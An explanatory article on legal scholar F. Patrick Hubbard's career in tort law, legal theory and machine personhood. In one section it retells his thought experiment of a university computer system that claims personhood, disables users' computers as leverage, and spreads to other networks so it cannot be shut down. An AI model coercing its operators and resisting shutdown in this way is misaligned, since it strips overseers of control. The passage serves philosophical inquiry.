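# F. Patrick Hubbard: a South Carolina tort scholar who wrote on robots and machine personhood

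## Who is F. Patrick Hubbard, and what was his career?

Francis Patrick Hubbard is an American legal scholar who taught at the University of South Carolina School of Law, in Columbia, from 1973 to 2018 and is now professor emeritus there. His main subject is tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. South Carolina lawyers know him best for *The South Carolina Law of Torts*, a treatise, or systematic guide, for lawyers and judges that he wrote with his colleague Robert L. Felix. He also proposed a test for when an intelligent machine should count as a legal person, in *Do Androids Dream?* (2011), and argued in *Sophisticated Robots* (2014) that existing American law could deal with the injuries that robots would cause.

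Robots matter to a tort scholar like Hubbard because some are big enough to hurt people. He had in mind large machines that move around among humans, especially driverless cars, and he expected many of the people they injured to go to court. A judge or jury must then decide whether the maker, the owner or nobody pays, mostly under tort law but partly under contract law. He presented an early version of the argument in 2012 at We Robot, a conference at the University of Miami's law school, and gave a talk on it to computer scientists at his own university in April 2016 (Hubbard, 2016).

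### Some legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. In Hubbard's account, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, broke it, and so caused an injury that the law will remedy. The defendant must then put the plaintiff, as far as money can, in the position the plaintiff would have been in without the wrong. Lawyers call this corrective justice, and it applies only after someone has been harmed. Hubbard gives the example of a driver who goes twenty miles an hour over the limit and hits nobody. A police officer can ticket the driver, but nobody can sue in tort because there is no harm to correct.

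Most accident cases depend on negligence, which means failure to take reasonable care. One common way to judge it is to ask what a "reasonable person" would have done. Hubbard also defines it by comparing costs. A person is negligent if they skip a feasible safety measure that costs less than the foreseeable accident costs it would have prevented, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose that a guard for a machine costs $100, and that without it the machine has one chance in a thousand of causing a $500,000 injury. The weighted accident cost is $500, so leaving off the guard is negligent. If the guard cost $600, leaving it off would not be negligent. Later knowledge and technology don't count, because the test is what the person could have foreseen and done at the time. Hubbard concedes that "reasonably foreseen" and "reasonably feasible" are extremely vague terms.

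Strict liability is liability that does not depend on proof of carelessness. It plays a smaller part than many people expect in products liability, the law on when makers and sellers must pay for injuries their products cause. A plaintiff has to show that a defect in the product caused the injury. For design defects, courts in most states use a test much like the one for negligence, based on whether a different design would have prevented more in injuries than it cost. Hubbard gives the example of a car without a shoulder harness, where the harness would have cost less than the injuries it prevented. Courts treat missing or inadequate warnings in a similar way. Liability is strict when the factory departs from its own plans. If the blueprint has four bolts and a particular machine went out with three, the maker is liable for the resulting injury even if its quality control was as good as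 anyone could reasonably ask.

The University of South Carolina faculty page *F. Patrick Hubbard* describes Hubbard as a legal realist who "actively relates his scholarship to the world outside the law school." Legal realists study the rules courts and officials state, what they do, and the effects of their actions. For example, the rules allow a patient to recover money from a careless surgeon. A realist will also want to know how many such patients sue, what juries give them, and whether surgeons behave any differently as a result.

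### Education and practice

Hubbard earned his BA at Davidson College, in North Carolina, in 1966 and his law degree at New York University in 1969, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2018). At NYU he was a Root-Tilden Scholar and a member of the law review, the student-run journal, which published his first piece of legal writing. It examined how proximate cause limits suits under section 4 of the Clayton Act, the federal provision that lets people sue over antitrust violations that injure their business or property. Proximate cause is a tort concept that keeps wrongdoers from being liable for consequences too remote from the wrong, so Hubbard was already working with tort ideas as a student, though in antitrust law.

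He practiced full time for only about three years. In 1969 he was an associate at Mudge, Rose, Guthrie and Alexander, a New York law firm, where he worked on construction and products liability cases. He then moved to Austin, Texas, and from 1970 to 1972 was a staff attorney at Community Legal Services, where he organized and supervised a law reform unit that handled major litigation in state and federal courts. Lawyers bring law reform suits to change a rule or an official practice for many people, as well as to help their own client. Hubbard showed a similar concern in a 1970 article, in which he looked for a way to protect people living in urban renewal areas through the duties that the local public agency owed them as their landlord.

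Yale gave him an LLM, a graduate degree in law, in 1973. South Carolina hired him as an assistant professor the same year.

### Forty-five years at South Carolina

Hubbard became an associate professor in 1976, served as assistant dean from 1976 to 1977, and was a full professor from 1980 until 2018. In those years he left only for visiting posts at two English universities, Southampton in 1987 and Birmingham in 1996, and at Florida Coastal School of Law in Jacksonville in 2002.

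Hubbard's colleagues in tort law included Felix and David Owen, who directed the school's Office of Tort Law Studies, according to the University of South Carolina's *David Owen*. Hubbard relies on Owen's book on products liability throughout the 2014 article, and he thanks both Felix and Owen for comments on drafts of that article and the 2011 one. He consulted Jason O'Kane, of the university's College of Engineering and Computing, on robotics.

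Hubbard still did some litigation as a professor. His CV lists work as attorney of record (the lawyer who formally represents a party before the court) in complex suits over defective products, medical malpractice and premises liability (the liability of owners and occupiers for injuries on their property). It gives neither the dates nor the side he represented. He handled products cases both before and after he began teaching, experience that many legal theorists lack.

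Hubbard's CV lists twelve courses he taught, including Torts, Products Liability, Evidence, Criminal Law, Administrative Law, Land Use Planning, State and Local Government, Professional Responsibility, Jurisprudence, Social Justice, and Law and Poverty. The last of these seems to follow from his time in Austin. The University of South Carolina law school now requires Torts of every student, and its course bulletin, *Law School (LAWS)*, divides the subject into intentional interference, negligence and strict liability.

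The twelfth is Computers and Law. The CV gives no year for the course, and a class with that title could have covered anything from software contracts to legal databases, so it may not have led to his robot articles. There is firmer evidence that he worked with computers well before he wrote about them, though on record-keeping rather than artificial intelligence. From 1988 to 1995 he directed a program, with money from the South Carolina Bar Foundation, to revise and expand a computer database of civil cases in the state's circuit courts, its main trial courts.

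Hubbard's faculty page still describes him as "currently" teaching Land Use Planning and Legal Theory. That line must date from before 2018, since the same page gives his title as emeritus and the University of South Carolina includes him in its list of retired law faculty. William C. Hubbard, who became dean of the same law school in 2020, is a different person, a business litigator and former president of the American Bar Association.

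### The Motley chair

By 2011 Hubbard was the Ronald L. Motley Distinguished Professor, a chair named for a famous tort lawyer. The rest of the title varies by source: "of Law" in the 2011 article and on his CV, "of Tort Law" in the 2014 article and in the University of South Carolina's *Deans and Professors*, and "of Tort Litigation" on the faculty page.

Ronald Motley (1944–2013) was a lawyer who represented plaintiffs. The son of a gas-station owner in North Charleston, he earned his law degree at the University of South Carolina in 1971, two years before Hubbard arrived. In the mid-1970s he began suing Johns Manville and other companies that sold asbestos products. The Los Angeles Times' *Ronald Motley dies at 68; lawyer took on tobacco, asbestos industries* (2013) credits him and his firm with recovering hundreds of millions of dollars for exposed workers and driving more than thirty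 asbestos companies into bankruptcy. They used profits from those cases to fund a campaign against the tobacco industry, which ended in 1998 with a $246 billion settlement and an estimated $2 billion in fees for the firm. Motley could be theatrical in court, and during one closing argument he sprayed a defense exhibit with a squirt gun.

The law school's links with Motley's firm continued after his death. Motley Rice's *University of South Carolina School of Law Scholarship and Civil Litigation Training* announced a memorial fund at the school for scholarships and a program in which third-year students work through a mock lawsuit from start to finish. In November 2023, the school was renamed for Joseph Rice, the firm's other founder, after he and his family gave it $30 million (Knauss, 2023).

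The named chair was an honor for a senior scholar and marked Hubbard as a leading figure in tort law at the school. It also linked his title to the plaintiffs' side of American litigation, where Motley grew rich on suits against manufacturers. Hubbard went on to argue that robot makers should remain open to such suits, but the chair's name alone is weak evidence that it influenced his argument. He was publishing on product defects by 1977, when Motley's asbestos work had barely started. He also uses a cost test for design defects that a plaintiffs' lawyer would not choose, since it frees a manufacturer from liability whenever the safer design would have cost more than the injuries it prevented.

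### Zoning and the realist label

The University of South Carolina calls Hubbard a realist and gives an example from land use law, which governs what owners may build and do on their property. He sat on the Columbia Planning Commission from March 1990 to 1995 and chaired it in 1994–95. He was a member of the city's Board of Zoning Appeals from 2008 to 2016 and its vice chair from 2009. He also founded the Old Shandon Neighborhood Association and was its president from 2002 to 2005. He worked on a committee that drafted amendments to the state act under which South Carolina's cities and counties make zoning rules.

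Hubbard served for eight years on the appeals board, a small group of citizens who vote on modest requests from property owners. The City of Columbia's *Board of Zoning Appeals Minutes* (2020) record a meeting in February 2020, four years after he left, whose agenda included a homeowner's covered porch that came too close to the street, an outdoor event space on Richland Street, and an alternative parking surface that the university wanted. The porch needed a variance, which is permission to depart from a zoning rule, in this case the required distance between house and street. The event space and the parking surface needed special exceptions, for uses that the rules allow only if the board approves them case by case. What an owner can build therefore depends on the board's votes as well as the zoning code.

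His zoning work doesn't show that he was a realist, since plenty of lawyers sit on zoning boards without holding any theory of law. The court database is better support for the label, because it was a tool for finding out what happens in civil cases. In the zoning work, he applied general rules to particular porches and parking lots, and he helped write some of the rules. He assisted the Judiciary Committee of the state senate with a bill on property rights that passed in 2003, changes to the law of eminent domain (the government's power to take private land for public use) in 2006, and a bill on dilapidated buildings in 2013 and 2014. He also helped the committee with tort reform, the movement for laws that limit tort suits or the damages awarded in them.

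In 2003 Hubbard published an article on the test the US Supreme Court set out in *Penn Central*, which courts use to decide whether a regulation burdens a landowner so heavily that the government must pay compensation. The question in his title was whether owners have "a fair chance of prevailing" under the test.

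## What did he contribute to tort law and legal theory?

Hubbard wrote for practicing lawyers as well as other professors. According to his CV, he organized the South Carolina Bar's yearly course on tort law from 1980 to 2012. *The South Carolina Law of Torts* served the same audience. Each American state has its own tort law, which its judges develop case by case and its legislature can change, so a lawyer whose client fell on a landlord's broken stairs in Columbia needs South Carolina's rules. A state treatise sets out those rules by topic, with the decisions and statutes behind them.

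Besides the treatise, Hubbard and Felix wrote a 1989 article on the liability of people who sell or lease homes and a 1992 article on how South Carolina should put comparative negligence into practice. Under comparative negligence, plaintiffs who were partly to blame recover less, in proportion to their share of the blame.

The fourth edition of the treatise, by Hubbard and Felix, came out in 2011. The South Carolina Bar issued another edition in 2023, but its online text names no author, so the wording may not be Hubbard's. It has general sections on the purposes of tort law and the process of litigation, and chapters on particular areas. The section on purposes, *The Policies Involved in Tort Law* (2023), lists preventing harm, spreading losses, protecting rights and "institutional considerations." It doesn't list compensation, because the Bar treats it as a means to those ends. Contract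 law also makes people pay damages, and hardly anyone calls compensation the goal of contracts.

Like Hubbard in his robot article, the Bar gives weight to preventing accidents efficiently, but it thinks efficiency can't decide every case. When a new drug goes on sale, its manufacturer can only guess at the costs and benefits, and may be badly wrong. Efficiency also doesn't determine who should pay for accidents that would cost too much to prevent. The Bar thinks whoever benefits from the activity may have to pay for them anyway. Spreading a loss, as insurance does, can be better than leaving one family to bear it, but courts generally leave loss-spreading to the legislature and won't hold a defendant liable just because it can absorb the cost.

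Fairness accounts for some of the remaining rules. Drivers expose one another to roughly the same risks, so an injured driver generally has to prove that someone was careless. People who blast with dynamite impose a risk on their neighbors that the neighbors don't impose in return, so they pay for blasting injuries even if they took every care. If a truck carrying dynamite to the site only dents a fender, the ordinary rule for car accidents applies.

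The Bar cites privacy as an example of a right that tort law came to protect. Once judges were convinced that people had this right, they allowed lawsuits over violations of it. Hubbard wrote about the subject under his own name in a 2018 book chapter, *The Need for Privacy Torts in an Era of Ubiquitous Disclosure and Surveillance*.

### Defective products

Hubbard's first articles on products liability appeared when the law was moving in favor of consumers. The treatise's fourth chapter, the South Carolina Bar's *Products Liability* (2023), describes the change. Courts had dropped the privity requirement, which let a person injured by a product sue only someone they had a contract with, usually the shop. South Carolina's legislature had also adopted section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law. That section makes suppliers strictly liable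 for defective products that are "unreasonably dangerous."

Courts still had to decide what "unreasonably dangerous" meant. Hubbard analyzed the phrase in a 1977 article, *Efficiency, Expectation, and Justice*. The first two words of the title correspond to tests that can lead to different results. Suppose a lawnmower's blade keeps spinning for several seconds after the user lets go of the handle. If every buyer knows this, the mower is no more dangerous than they expect, but it may still be inefficient if a $10 brake would prevent far more than $10 in injuries per mower. Conversely, a product may have a hidden danger that buyers don't expect but that would cost too much to remove. Justice concerns whether the buyer or the maker ought to bear the loss.

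In 1978 Hubbard published a model for strict liability in *Reasonable Human Expectations*. He called it "normative," meaning that it concerns what people are entitled to expect from a product and not only what they actually believe about it. If the test were purely factual instead, a manufacturer with a terrible reputation could escape liability because nobody expected its products to be safe.

Since then the law has moved back toward fault. According to the South Carolina Bar, the state's courts now follow the Restatement (Third)'s more fault-based approach to design defects and have limited recovery for purely economic losses. The cost test in Hubbard's robot article is closer to this later law than to the consumer-friendly law of the 1970s.

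His last listed article on products, written with Evan Sobocinski and published in 2018, is about crashworthiness, a car's ability to protect the people inside it during a crash. Suppose a careless driver hits a tree and should have suffered only a broken arm, but a badly designed fuel tank ruptures and causes severe burns. The manufacturer will argue that comparative negligence should reduce the award, since there would have been no fire without the bad driving. The driver will answer that the tank should have withstood the crash, and that manufacturers know careless driving causes many crashes. The article's title calls this a "collision" between sellers' responsibility for safety and comparative fault.

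### Counting verdicts

Hubbard also collected evidence on what South Carolina juries did. In 1986 he directed the South Carolina Civil Jury Research Project and wrote its report. His study of civil jury verdicts in the state's circuit courts from 1976 to 1985, published in the South Carolina Law Review in 1987, won the law school's award for an outstanding faculty publication. He later extended this kind of work with his court database, whose design he described in a 1996 article.

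Hubbard studied punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. In South Carolina, the conduct must be reckless, willful, wanton or malicious, according to Hedrick Gardner's *South Carolina Civil Liability* (2025), a law firm's guide. The plaintiff must also win actual damages to receive punitive ones. The South Carolina Bar's handbook *Amount of Award* (2017) credits Hubbard with showing that punitive awards were uncommon in the state, particularly in product liability, medical malpractice and premises liability cases. It quotes his follow-up research: "Punitive awards are rare and, with occasional exceptions, are relatively modest."

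National figures in the handbook show a similar pattern. In the 75 most populous counties, juries in 2001 awarded punitive damages to 6% of the plaintiffs who won, with a median award of $50,000. A later federal study of state court trials in 2005 found a rate of 5% and a median of $64,000. In three quarters of the trials with both punitive and compensatory damages, the punitive award was at most three times the compensatory award.

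Hubbard's evidence counts heavily against the popular complaint that South Carolina juries routinely awarded punitive damages. The South Carolina Bar goes too far, though, in treating it as proof that limits on those damages were unnecessary. Most civil cases settle before trial, and a company deciding how much to offer will consider the worst verdict it might face as well as the typical one, so rare awards can affect many cases that never reach a jury.

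### Tort reform

The people making that complaint belonged to the tort reform movement, which Hubbard followed for decades. His 1989 article on what malpractice suits and tort reform meant to doctors treated the reforms as important partly for their symbolism. His main account, *The Nature and Impact of the "Tort Reform" Movement* (2006), described a campaign of more than thirty years by "repeat players on the defense side." Repeat players, such as insurers and manufacturers, are in court so often that changing a rule can be worth more to them than winning a case. An injured person who sues once in a lifetime has much less reason to lobby.

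At first the campaigners reacted to particular "crises," mainly periods when liability insurance became expensive or hard to get, but in the 1980s they built permanent organizations. Hubbard reviewed the arguments for and against the rules they wanted, but he thought the rules might matter less than who was making them. Judges had developed most tort law through common-law reasoning, deciding individual disputes in light of earlier decisions. The campaigners turned to legislatures, and Hubbard expected "legislation, politics, money, and rhetoric" to play a growing part in tort law.

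He was probably right about the rhetoric. Nearly twenty years later, Daniels and Martin (2025), in *The Rule of Law is Fragile*, still saw the movement portraying civil justice as a dystopia, and argued that this undermines the courts' legitimacy and people's access to them. But his description of the movement is incomplete. Plaintiffs' firms such as Motley's are also repeat players with a great deal at stake in the rules. A legislature can also gather evidence about a whole class of cases, while a judge mostly hears about one.

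Supporters of tort reform make an economic argument. Nixon (2013), in *Ten Years of Tort Reform in Texas*, written with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, argued that prosperity depends on efficient and fair courts because markets need property protected, contracts enforced and product warranties made reliable. Reformers add that some juries award sums with no sensible relation to deterrence. They often cited the Florida jury that awarded $145 billion in punitive damages against cigarette companies. Hubbard could accept Nixon's premise about fair courts without accepting the reforms. They disagreed about whether the existing courts were unfair to defendants, a question that verdict data can help answer.

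Hubbard also took part in South Carolina's own reforms. In January 2004 he wrote a report for the state bar on the proposals being discussed. Two of the bills he worked on for the state senate's Judiciary Committee became law in 2005, and in 2005 and 2006 he advised the committee on liability for "bad medical outcomes." His CV doesn't show which provisions he drafted or whether he supported the bills, so this work isn't evidence that he had changed his mind about the movement.

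One of the 2005 changes, described in the South Carolina Bar's *The Process of Tort Litigation* (2023), deals with offers of judgment. Either side can make a formal offer to end the case on stated terms. If the other side refuses and the offering party then does at least as well at trial, the side that refused faces consequences. The rule would apply, for example, to a plaintiff who turns down $80,000 and wins $60,000. It makes refusing an offer and going to trial riskier, but it doesn't change what counts as negligence.

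In 2011 the legislature went further and capped punitive damages for claims arising from 2012 on. The cap is three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater, with a higher limit in some circumstances. A plaintiff with $100,000 in compensatory damages can normally get up to $500,000 in punitive damages, and one with $1 million can get up to $3 million. The law firm Hedrick Gardner still listed the cap in 2025.

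### Punitive damages and the Constitution

While states were adopting caps, the US Supreme Court was developing its own limits on punitive damages under the Due Process Clause, which bars states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Substantive Due Process Limits on Punitive Damages Awards*, Hubbard (2008) had few objections to the early decisions, which left the states room to run their own systems. He objected to the cases from *BMW v. Gore* (1996) onward, in which he thought the Court had begun to micromanage the size of awards.

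In *Gore*, BMW had sold a repaired car as new. The Court said judges should consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the punitive award to the actual or potential harm, and the criminal or regulatory penalties for similar conduct. The ratios below compare punitive awards only with compensatory damages, so they leave out potential harm.

| Case | Compensatory | Punitive | Approximate ratio | Supreme Court's decision |
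|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld the award |
| *Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Found it grossly excessive |
| *Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Reversed the award |
| *Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Sent the case back over the jury instructions |

A lawyer could not have predicted these results from the ratios. The Court can explain *TXO*, since potential harm can justify a larger award, but judges have a good deal of freedom in estimating harm that never happened. Hubbard complained that the test was vague and inconsistent and lacked an adequate theory of punishment.

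His best example was *Philip Morris v. Williams*, a suit over a smoker's death. The Court held that a jury may consider the harm a company did to other people when judging how reprehensible its conduct was, but may not punish the company directly for that harm. Jurors who would award $10 million for deceiving one smoker might raise the award to $50 million after learning that the same lie hurt thousands of others, because they now think the conduct was worse. Hubbard asked what the extra $40 million was for, if not the harm to the others. Four dissenting justices also found the distinction unclear, and he doubted that a trial judge could explain it to a jury.

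The article's subtitle, *"Morals Without Technique"?*, comes from Karl Llewellyn, a leading legal realist: "Technique without morals is a menace; but morals without technique is a mess." Hubbard thought the Court had a moral aim, preventing excessive punishment, but no workable method. He offered no formula of his own, but he wanted the justices to work out a coherent framework and to defer more to state courts and legislatures, even though he worried about the influence of money on legislation.

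The main argument for a constitutional limit is fair notice. A company should be able to foresee how severe a penalty might be, and some awards are so disproportionate that nobody could have foreseen them. The Court's test is so vague that it gives little notice either, so Hubbard's criticism weakens the Court's version of this argument, though it doesn't defeat the argument itself. *The End Of An Era* (2011), a later article in the same law review, called the Court's rules "complex and constitutionally dubious" and said the Court's intervention in punitive damages was over.

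### Legal philosophy

Hubbard wrote about the nature of law before he wrote about product liability. His 1976 article *"One Man's Theory . . ."* examined the work of H.L.A. Hart, the most influential English-speaking legal philosopher of the twentieth century. Hart described law as a system of two kinds of rules. Some tell people what to do, such as the rule against theft. Others determine how officials make, change and apply law. The most important of these is the "rule of recognition," the test that officials accept for deciding what counts as law. British officials, for example, accept that what Parliament enacts is law.

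Hubbard called his article a "metatheoretical" analysis, meaning that he studied Hart's model as a theory and did not just use it to describe law. Hart's rule of recognition would interest a realist because it exists only if officials follow it. Hubbard returned to the rule in a 2011 article on populist law-making and the constitutional limits on taking private property.

In *Taking Persons Seriously* (1978), he applied legal philosophy to social disputes in a changing neighborhood. The title echoes Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously*, published the year before, which argued that individuals have rights that the general welfare can't simply override. That view is hard to apply to neighborhood disputes, because people on both sides have homes and ways of life to protect. The article also connects his early work for tenants in urban renewal areas with his later service on zoning boards.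 In the same year he published an article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading philosophy journal, on justice and the limits to economic growth.

### Death sentences and *McCleskey v. Kemp*

Hubbard's best-known piece of legal theory, *'Reasonable Levels of Arbitrariness' in Death Sentencing Patterns* (Hubbard, 1985), is about how courts should treat statistics that seem to show unfairness in who receives a death sentence. He had published a preliminary inquiry into capital punishment in South Carolina in 1982.

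Whether sentences are arbitrary can't be determined from statistics alone. Someone has to decide which murders are alike, for example whether killing a shopkeeper during a robbery is comparable to killing a police officer during one. Someone also has to decide who must prove what, how much unexplained variation is too much, and what a pattern across many cases means for a single defendant. Hubbard considered these decisions subjective, so a review for arbitrariness is itself somewhat arbitrary.

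Hubbard recommended a "tragic perspective" on the death penalty. In his view, the values Americans share can't settle whether executions are just, and the usual positions on the death penalty are ways of avoiding that dilemma. He thought courts needed a realistic standard for how much arbitrariness to accept, but had set one that was almost impossible for a defendant to meet. In his view, this let them treat the death penalty as legitimate but sacrificed honesty and perhaps equal treatment.

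The U.S. Supreme Court considered the issue in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Georgia had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for murdering a white person during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study of nearly 2,500 Georgia homicides led by the law professor David Baldus. After accounting for about 230 nonracial factors, the study found that race still affected sentencing, especially the victim's race. In the middle range of cases, where juries had the most discretion, they imposed death in 34% of cases with white victims and 14% of those with Black victims.

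McCleskey lost five to four. The majority assumed the statistics were valid but held that they didn't show a constitutionally significant risk of bias. It pointed to Georgia's safeguards, which included a separate sentencing hearing, a requirement that the jury find at least one aggravating circumstance, and automatic review by the state supreme court. It also feared that accepting McCleskey's claim would open every kind of criminal sentence to similar challenges.

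The case did quote Hubbard's article, as his CV says, but the quotation is in Justice William Brennan's dissent. Brennan was answering the point about safeguards. Earlier decisions had assumed that Georgia's procedures would keep sentencing fair, and he thought the Baldus study had now tested that assumption. He quoted Hubbard on such models of fair procedure: "we must critique its performance in terms of its results." The other three dissenters joined that part of the opinion.

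Brennan used only part of the article. He believed the death penalty was always unconstitutional, while Hubbard had treated both opposition to it and support for it as ways of avoiding the dilemma. They agreed on how to judge a legal procedure, and the sentence Brennan chose sums up well the realism that also led Hubbard to count jury verdicts.

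## How did he come to argue that a machine could be a legal person?

Hubbard had been writing about how the law should treat persons since at least *Taking Persons Seriously* in 1978. By December 2010 he had posted a 99-page draft of *Do Androids Dream?* on SSRN, a website for scholarly papers. A law blog summarized the draft that month in *Personhood and IT systems* (2010), and the Temple Law Review published the article in 2011.

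In the introduction and conclusion, Hubbard gives only a general purpose for speculating about technology, "primarily to understand what it means to be human." He doesn't explain there what drew him to the subject, so any account of how he came to it is an inference from his earlier work, his footnotes and the people he thanks.

The best clue is Hubbard's 1996 law review article *Justice, Creativity, and Popular Culture*, about the "jurisprudence" of the country singer Mary Chapin Carpenter. Part of it compared Christianity with the political theory of John Rawls, the American liberal philosopher. Hubbard cites the 1996 article in the androids article, which opens with a line from Carpenter's song "The Hard Way" about having one life we are given and another we make.

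His account of the person uses the same idea. Rawls described a human life as one "lived according to a plan," and Ronald Dworkin thought people create their lives much as an artist creates a painting. If being a person means making a life for oneself, it isn't obvious that only a human could do it. Hubbard had combined liberal theory, creativity and popular culture in the Carpenter article, and he did so again fifteen years later, in 2011, with science fiction in place of songs. The earlier article probably didn't lead him to robots by itself.

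Hubbard thanks Ngaire Naffine, along with his tort colleagues Felix and Owen, for comments on a draft. Naffine had written *Law's Meaning of Life* (2009), a book on how lawyers imagine the legal person. Hubbard took from it the description of children as "persons in training," which he later applies to machines. The acknowledgment doesn't show that Naffine suggested the topic.

### A computer that refuses to be property

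Hubbard asks the reader to imagine turning on a computer at work and finding a message from the University Computer System. The message says the system is now a person and refuses to be a slave. It offers the university 70% of its computing capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. Until they reach an agreement, no desktop computer will work unless its user disconnects it from the internet. No hacker is behind the message. Trying to shut the system down would be useless, because it seems to have merged with large systems at other campuses, government offices and major businesses.

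The system claims that it has the abilities that make a human a person, such as making a plan for its life and carrying it out, and that nobody may therefore own it. Someone could accept the first claim and still reject the second. Hubbard's example is that many cultures still deny women parts of legal personhood, although women clearly have these abilities. He treats having the abilities as a question of fact and granting rights as a matter of law and politics.

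Hubbard builds his argument on John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that every human has "a property in his own person." Locke thought humans were equal because they belong to the same species and have the same faculties. Hubbard relies only on the faculties. He argues that people who justify owning animals by pointing to humans' superior reasoning and self-awareness are inconsistent if they deny self-ownership to a machine that has both. The machine's right is only prima facie, meaning it holds unless someone has a very good independent reason to refuse it.

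This argument has a gap, because capacity can't be the whole basis of human rights. Nobody may own a newborn baby or an adult with a profound intellectual disability, though some apes can do more than either. Hubbard discusses the charge of speciesism, or arbitrary preference for one's own species, but doesn't try to settle the debate over animals. His argument still holds if passing the test is only one way to qualify. A machine that passes has a claim to self-ownership, while an entity that fails might still deserve some lesser protection.

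Hubbard defends a narrow right, self-ownership. He thinks it has to come first, since an entity with an owner has its other rights only as long as the owner allows them. He leaves moral personhood aside because he thinks it raises different and in some ways stricter issues. He also doesn't decide who would administer his test, or whether a machine could vote, hold office or marry. The question of voting could get hard, because if every machine had a vote, a company could swing a local election by making ten thousand copies of one.

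Corporations have a kind of legal personhood that does not include self-ownership. The law has treated them as persons for centuries, and they can own property and claim free speech, but their owners can buy, sell or dissolve them almost at will. They would fail Hubbard's test because they can think and act only through humans.

### Lawrence Solum's earlier essay

Hubbard overstated the novelty of his question when he wrote that it had "never received detailed jurisprudential analysis." Nineteen years earlier, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) had asked whether an AI could become a legal person. He examined two cases: an attempt to appoint an AI as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit, and an AI's claim to individual rights under the US Constitution. Solum credited Christopher Stone with having already raised the question about computers,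 in a footnote to a 1972 essay on whether trees should be able to sue.

Hubbard cites about forty pages of Solum's essay for their discussion of trustees and constitutional rights, and cites the essay again for its criticism of the argument that machines lack something essential to persons.

Hubbard's statement is easier to defend if it refers only to self-ownership. Solum mainly used legal cases to advance the debate over whether artificial intelligence was possible. Hubbard asked what an intelligent artifact would be entitled to, and proposed one test for machines, corporations, altered humans and altered animals. But the Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery, so a claim to constitutional rights is close to a claim to self-ownership, and Hubbard was adding to an existing discussion.

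### The three-part test

To pass Hubbard's test, an entity must behave in ways that show:

1. that it can interact with the world around it, and can think and communicate at a complex level;
2. that it sees itself as a distinct self and cares about carrying out a plan for its life;
3. that it can belong to a community of persons, if only because each side benefits.

Part of the interaction requirement is easy to meet, since animals and some machines already take in information and respond to it. Complex thought and communication are harder, and Hubbard includes them because people use them to distinguish themselves from animals. The entity has to learn from experience, but it needs no more than ordinary human intelligence. It doesn't need any particular sense, since blind and deaf people are persons, and in principle it doesn't even need a body.

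To decide whether an entity has a sense of self, Hubbard looks for behavior that indicates consciousness and avoids the question of what consciousness is. The entity must understand itself as the same individual over time and have some idea of what it wants to do with its life. It must also care whether it succeeds. A thermostat has the goal of reaching a certain temperature, but it doesn't care whether it does. Hubbard requires the entity to care about surviving and to have some purpose beyond survival.

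Hubbard would accept a very modest purpose. Rawls imagined a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but most enjoys counting blades of grass in geometrically shaped lawns. A machine that took pleasure in an activity like this would meet Hubbard's requirement. He doesn't require jealousy, rage or deep sorrow, because people who seem to lack a full range of emotions are still persons. He also thinks that building extreme emotions into a machine just to make it more human would raise serious ethical issues about how we treat it.

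Hubbard's standard for community requires only that an entity be rational, in Rawls's sense of pursuing its own ends intelligently. It need not also be reasonable, which for Rawls means willing to cooperate on fair terms. The entity must be able to take part in a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps because neither expects to gain by breaking it. Hubbard also draws on Hart, whose theory he had analyzed in 1976, to distinguish being obliged to do something from having an obligation to do it. Someone facing a gunman is obliged to hand over the money but has no obligation to do so. A machine that obeyed the law only out of prudence, as the victim obeys the gunman, could meet Hubbard's standard.

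Hubbard gave three reasons for this. People would probably refuse to believe that a machine had a sense of justice, however good the evidence. Human political systems can run on self-interest alone, and relations between countries often do. People may also have to treat a machine as a person before it can develop a sense of fairness, as they do with children. The philosopher Mary Midgley had objected that mutual terror among egoists could never produce a culture. Hubbard agreed that humans need richer relationships than that, but thought a legal community could function without them.

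The machine must therefore care about its own plan, but it doesn't have to care about people. It only needs to understand their point of view well enough to deal with them, and simulated sympathy is enough.

### Judging a machine by its behavior

Hubbard modeled his test on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation with someone who can't see it. His test also covers learning, creativity and having a life plan.

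*Personhood and IT systems* summarized his proposal without criticizing it. But the main objection to behavioral tests was already well known. A machine might act like a person without having any thoughts or feelings. Solum describes the most famous version of this objection, by the philosopher John Searle. In it, someone who knows no Chinese is locked in a room. People outside send in Chinese writing, and the person inside uses an English rule book to match the shapes of the characters and send back others. The people outside are convinced that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the person inside doesn't. Searle argues that a computer likewise doesn't understand anything merely by running a program.

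Hubbard's best reply is that we can't observe consciousness in other humans either. We infer it from their behavior, so we need a good reason to refuse to do the same for a machine that behaves similarly. He borrows an example from the philosopher Oswald Hanfling, about a robot named Edward who passes for human for several years and then reveals that he is a robot. It would be strange if Edward stopped being a person at that moment. Hubbard answers the objection that someone can switch off or rewrite a machine's software by saying that drugs can switch off human capacities too, and that this doesn't lead us to treat people as property.

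He also compares thinking with flying. Airplanes don't fly as birds do, but nobody says they only simulate flight. This comparison is weaker, because flight is just moving through the air, so nothing is missing when a machine does it differently. Caring may involve more than behavior, and Hubbard sometimes assumes that it does. He says the robots of his day only simulated emotion, which is a hard distinction to draw if only behavior counts.

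He could answer that people could tell those robots' apparent feelings weren't real, because they showed only in narrow situations. A machine that pursued its own plan for years, even when doing so put it at a disadvantage, would be more convincing. This fits his test, which requires concern for a life plan, not just statements about one.

The difference matters more now that machines write fluently. *Not Quite Like Us?* (Gervais, 2023) quotes a chatbot Microsoft released in February 2023: "I want to be whoever I want." A program trained on human writing can produce that sentence because people write such things, so it is poor evidence that the program wants anything. The sentence alone wouldn't come close to showing that the program passes Hubbard's test.

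Hubbard expected people to make mistakes in both directions when judging whether a machine was a person. To protect their special status, they might demand conclusive proof of a kind no human could give. Some humans have even failed the Turing test. People might also be too generous, since they react to robotic dogs as if the dogs were real and apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices.

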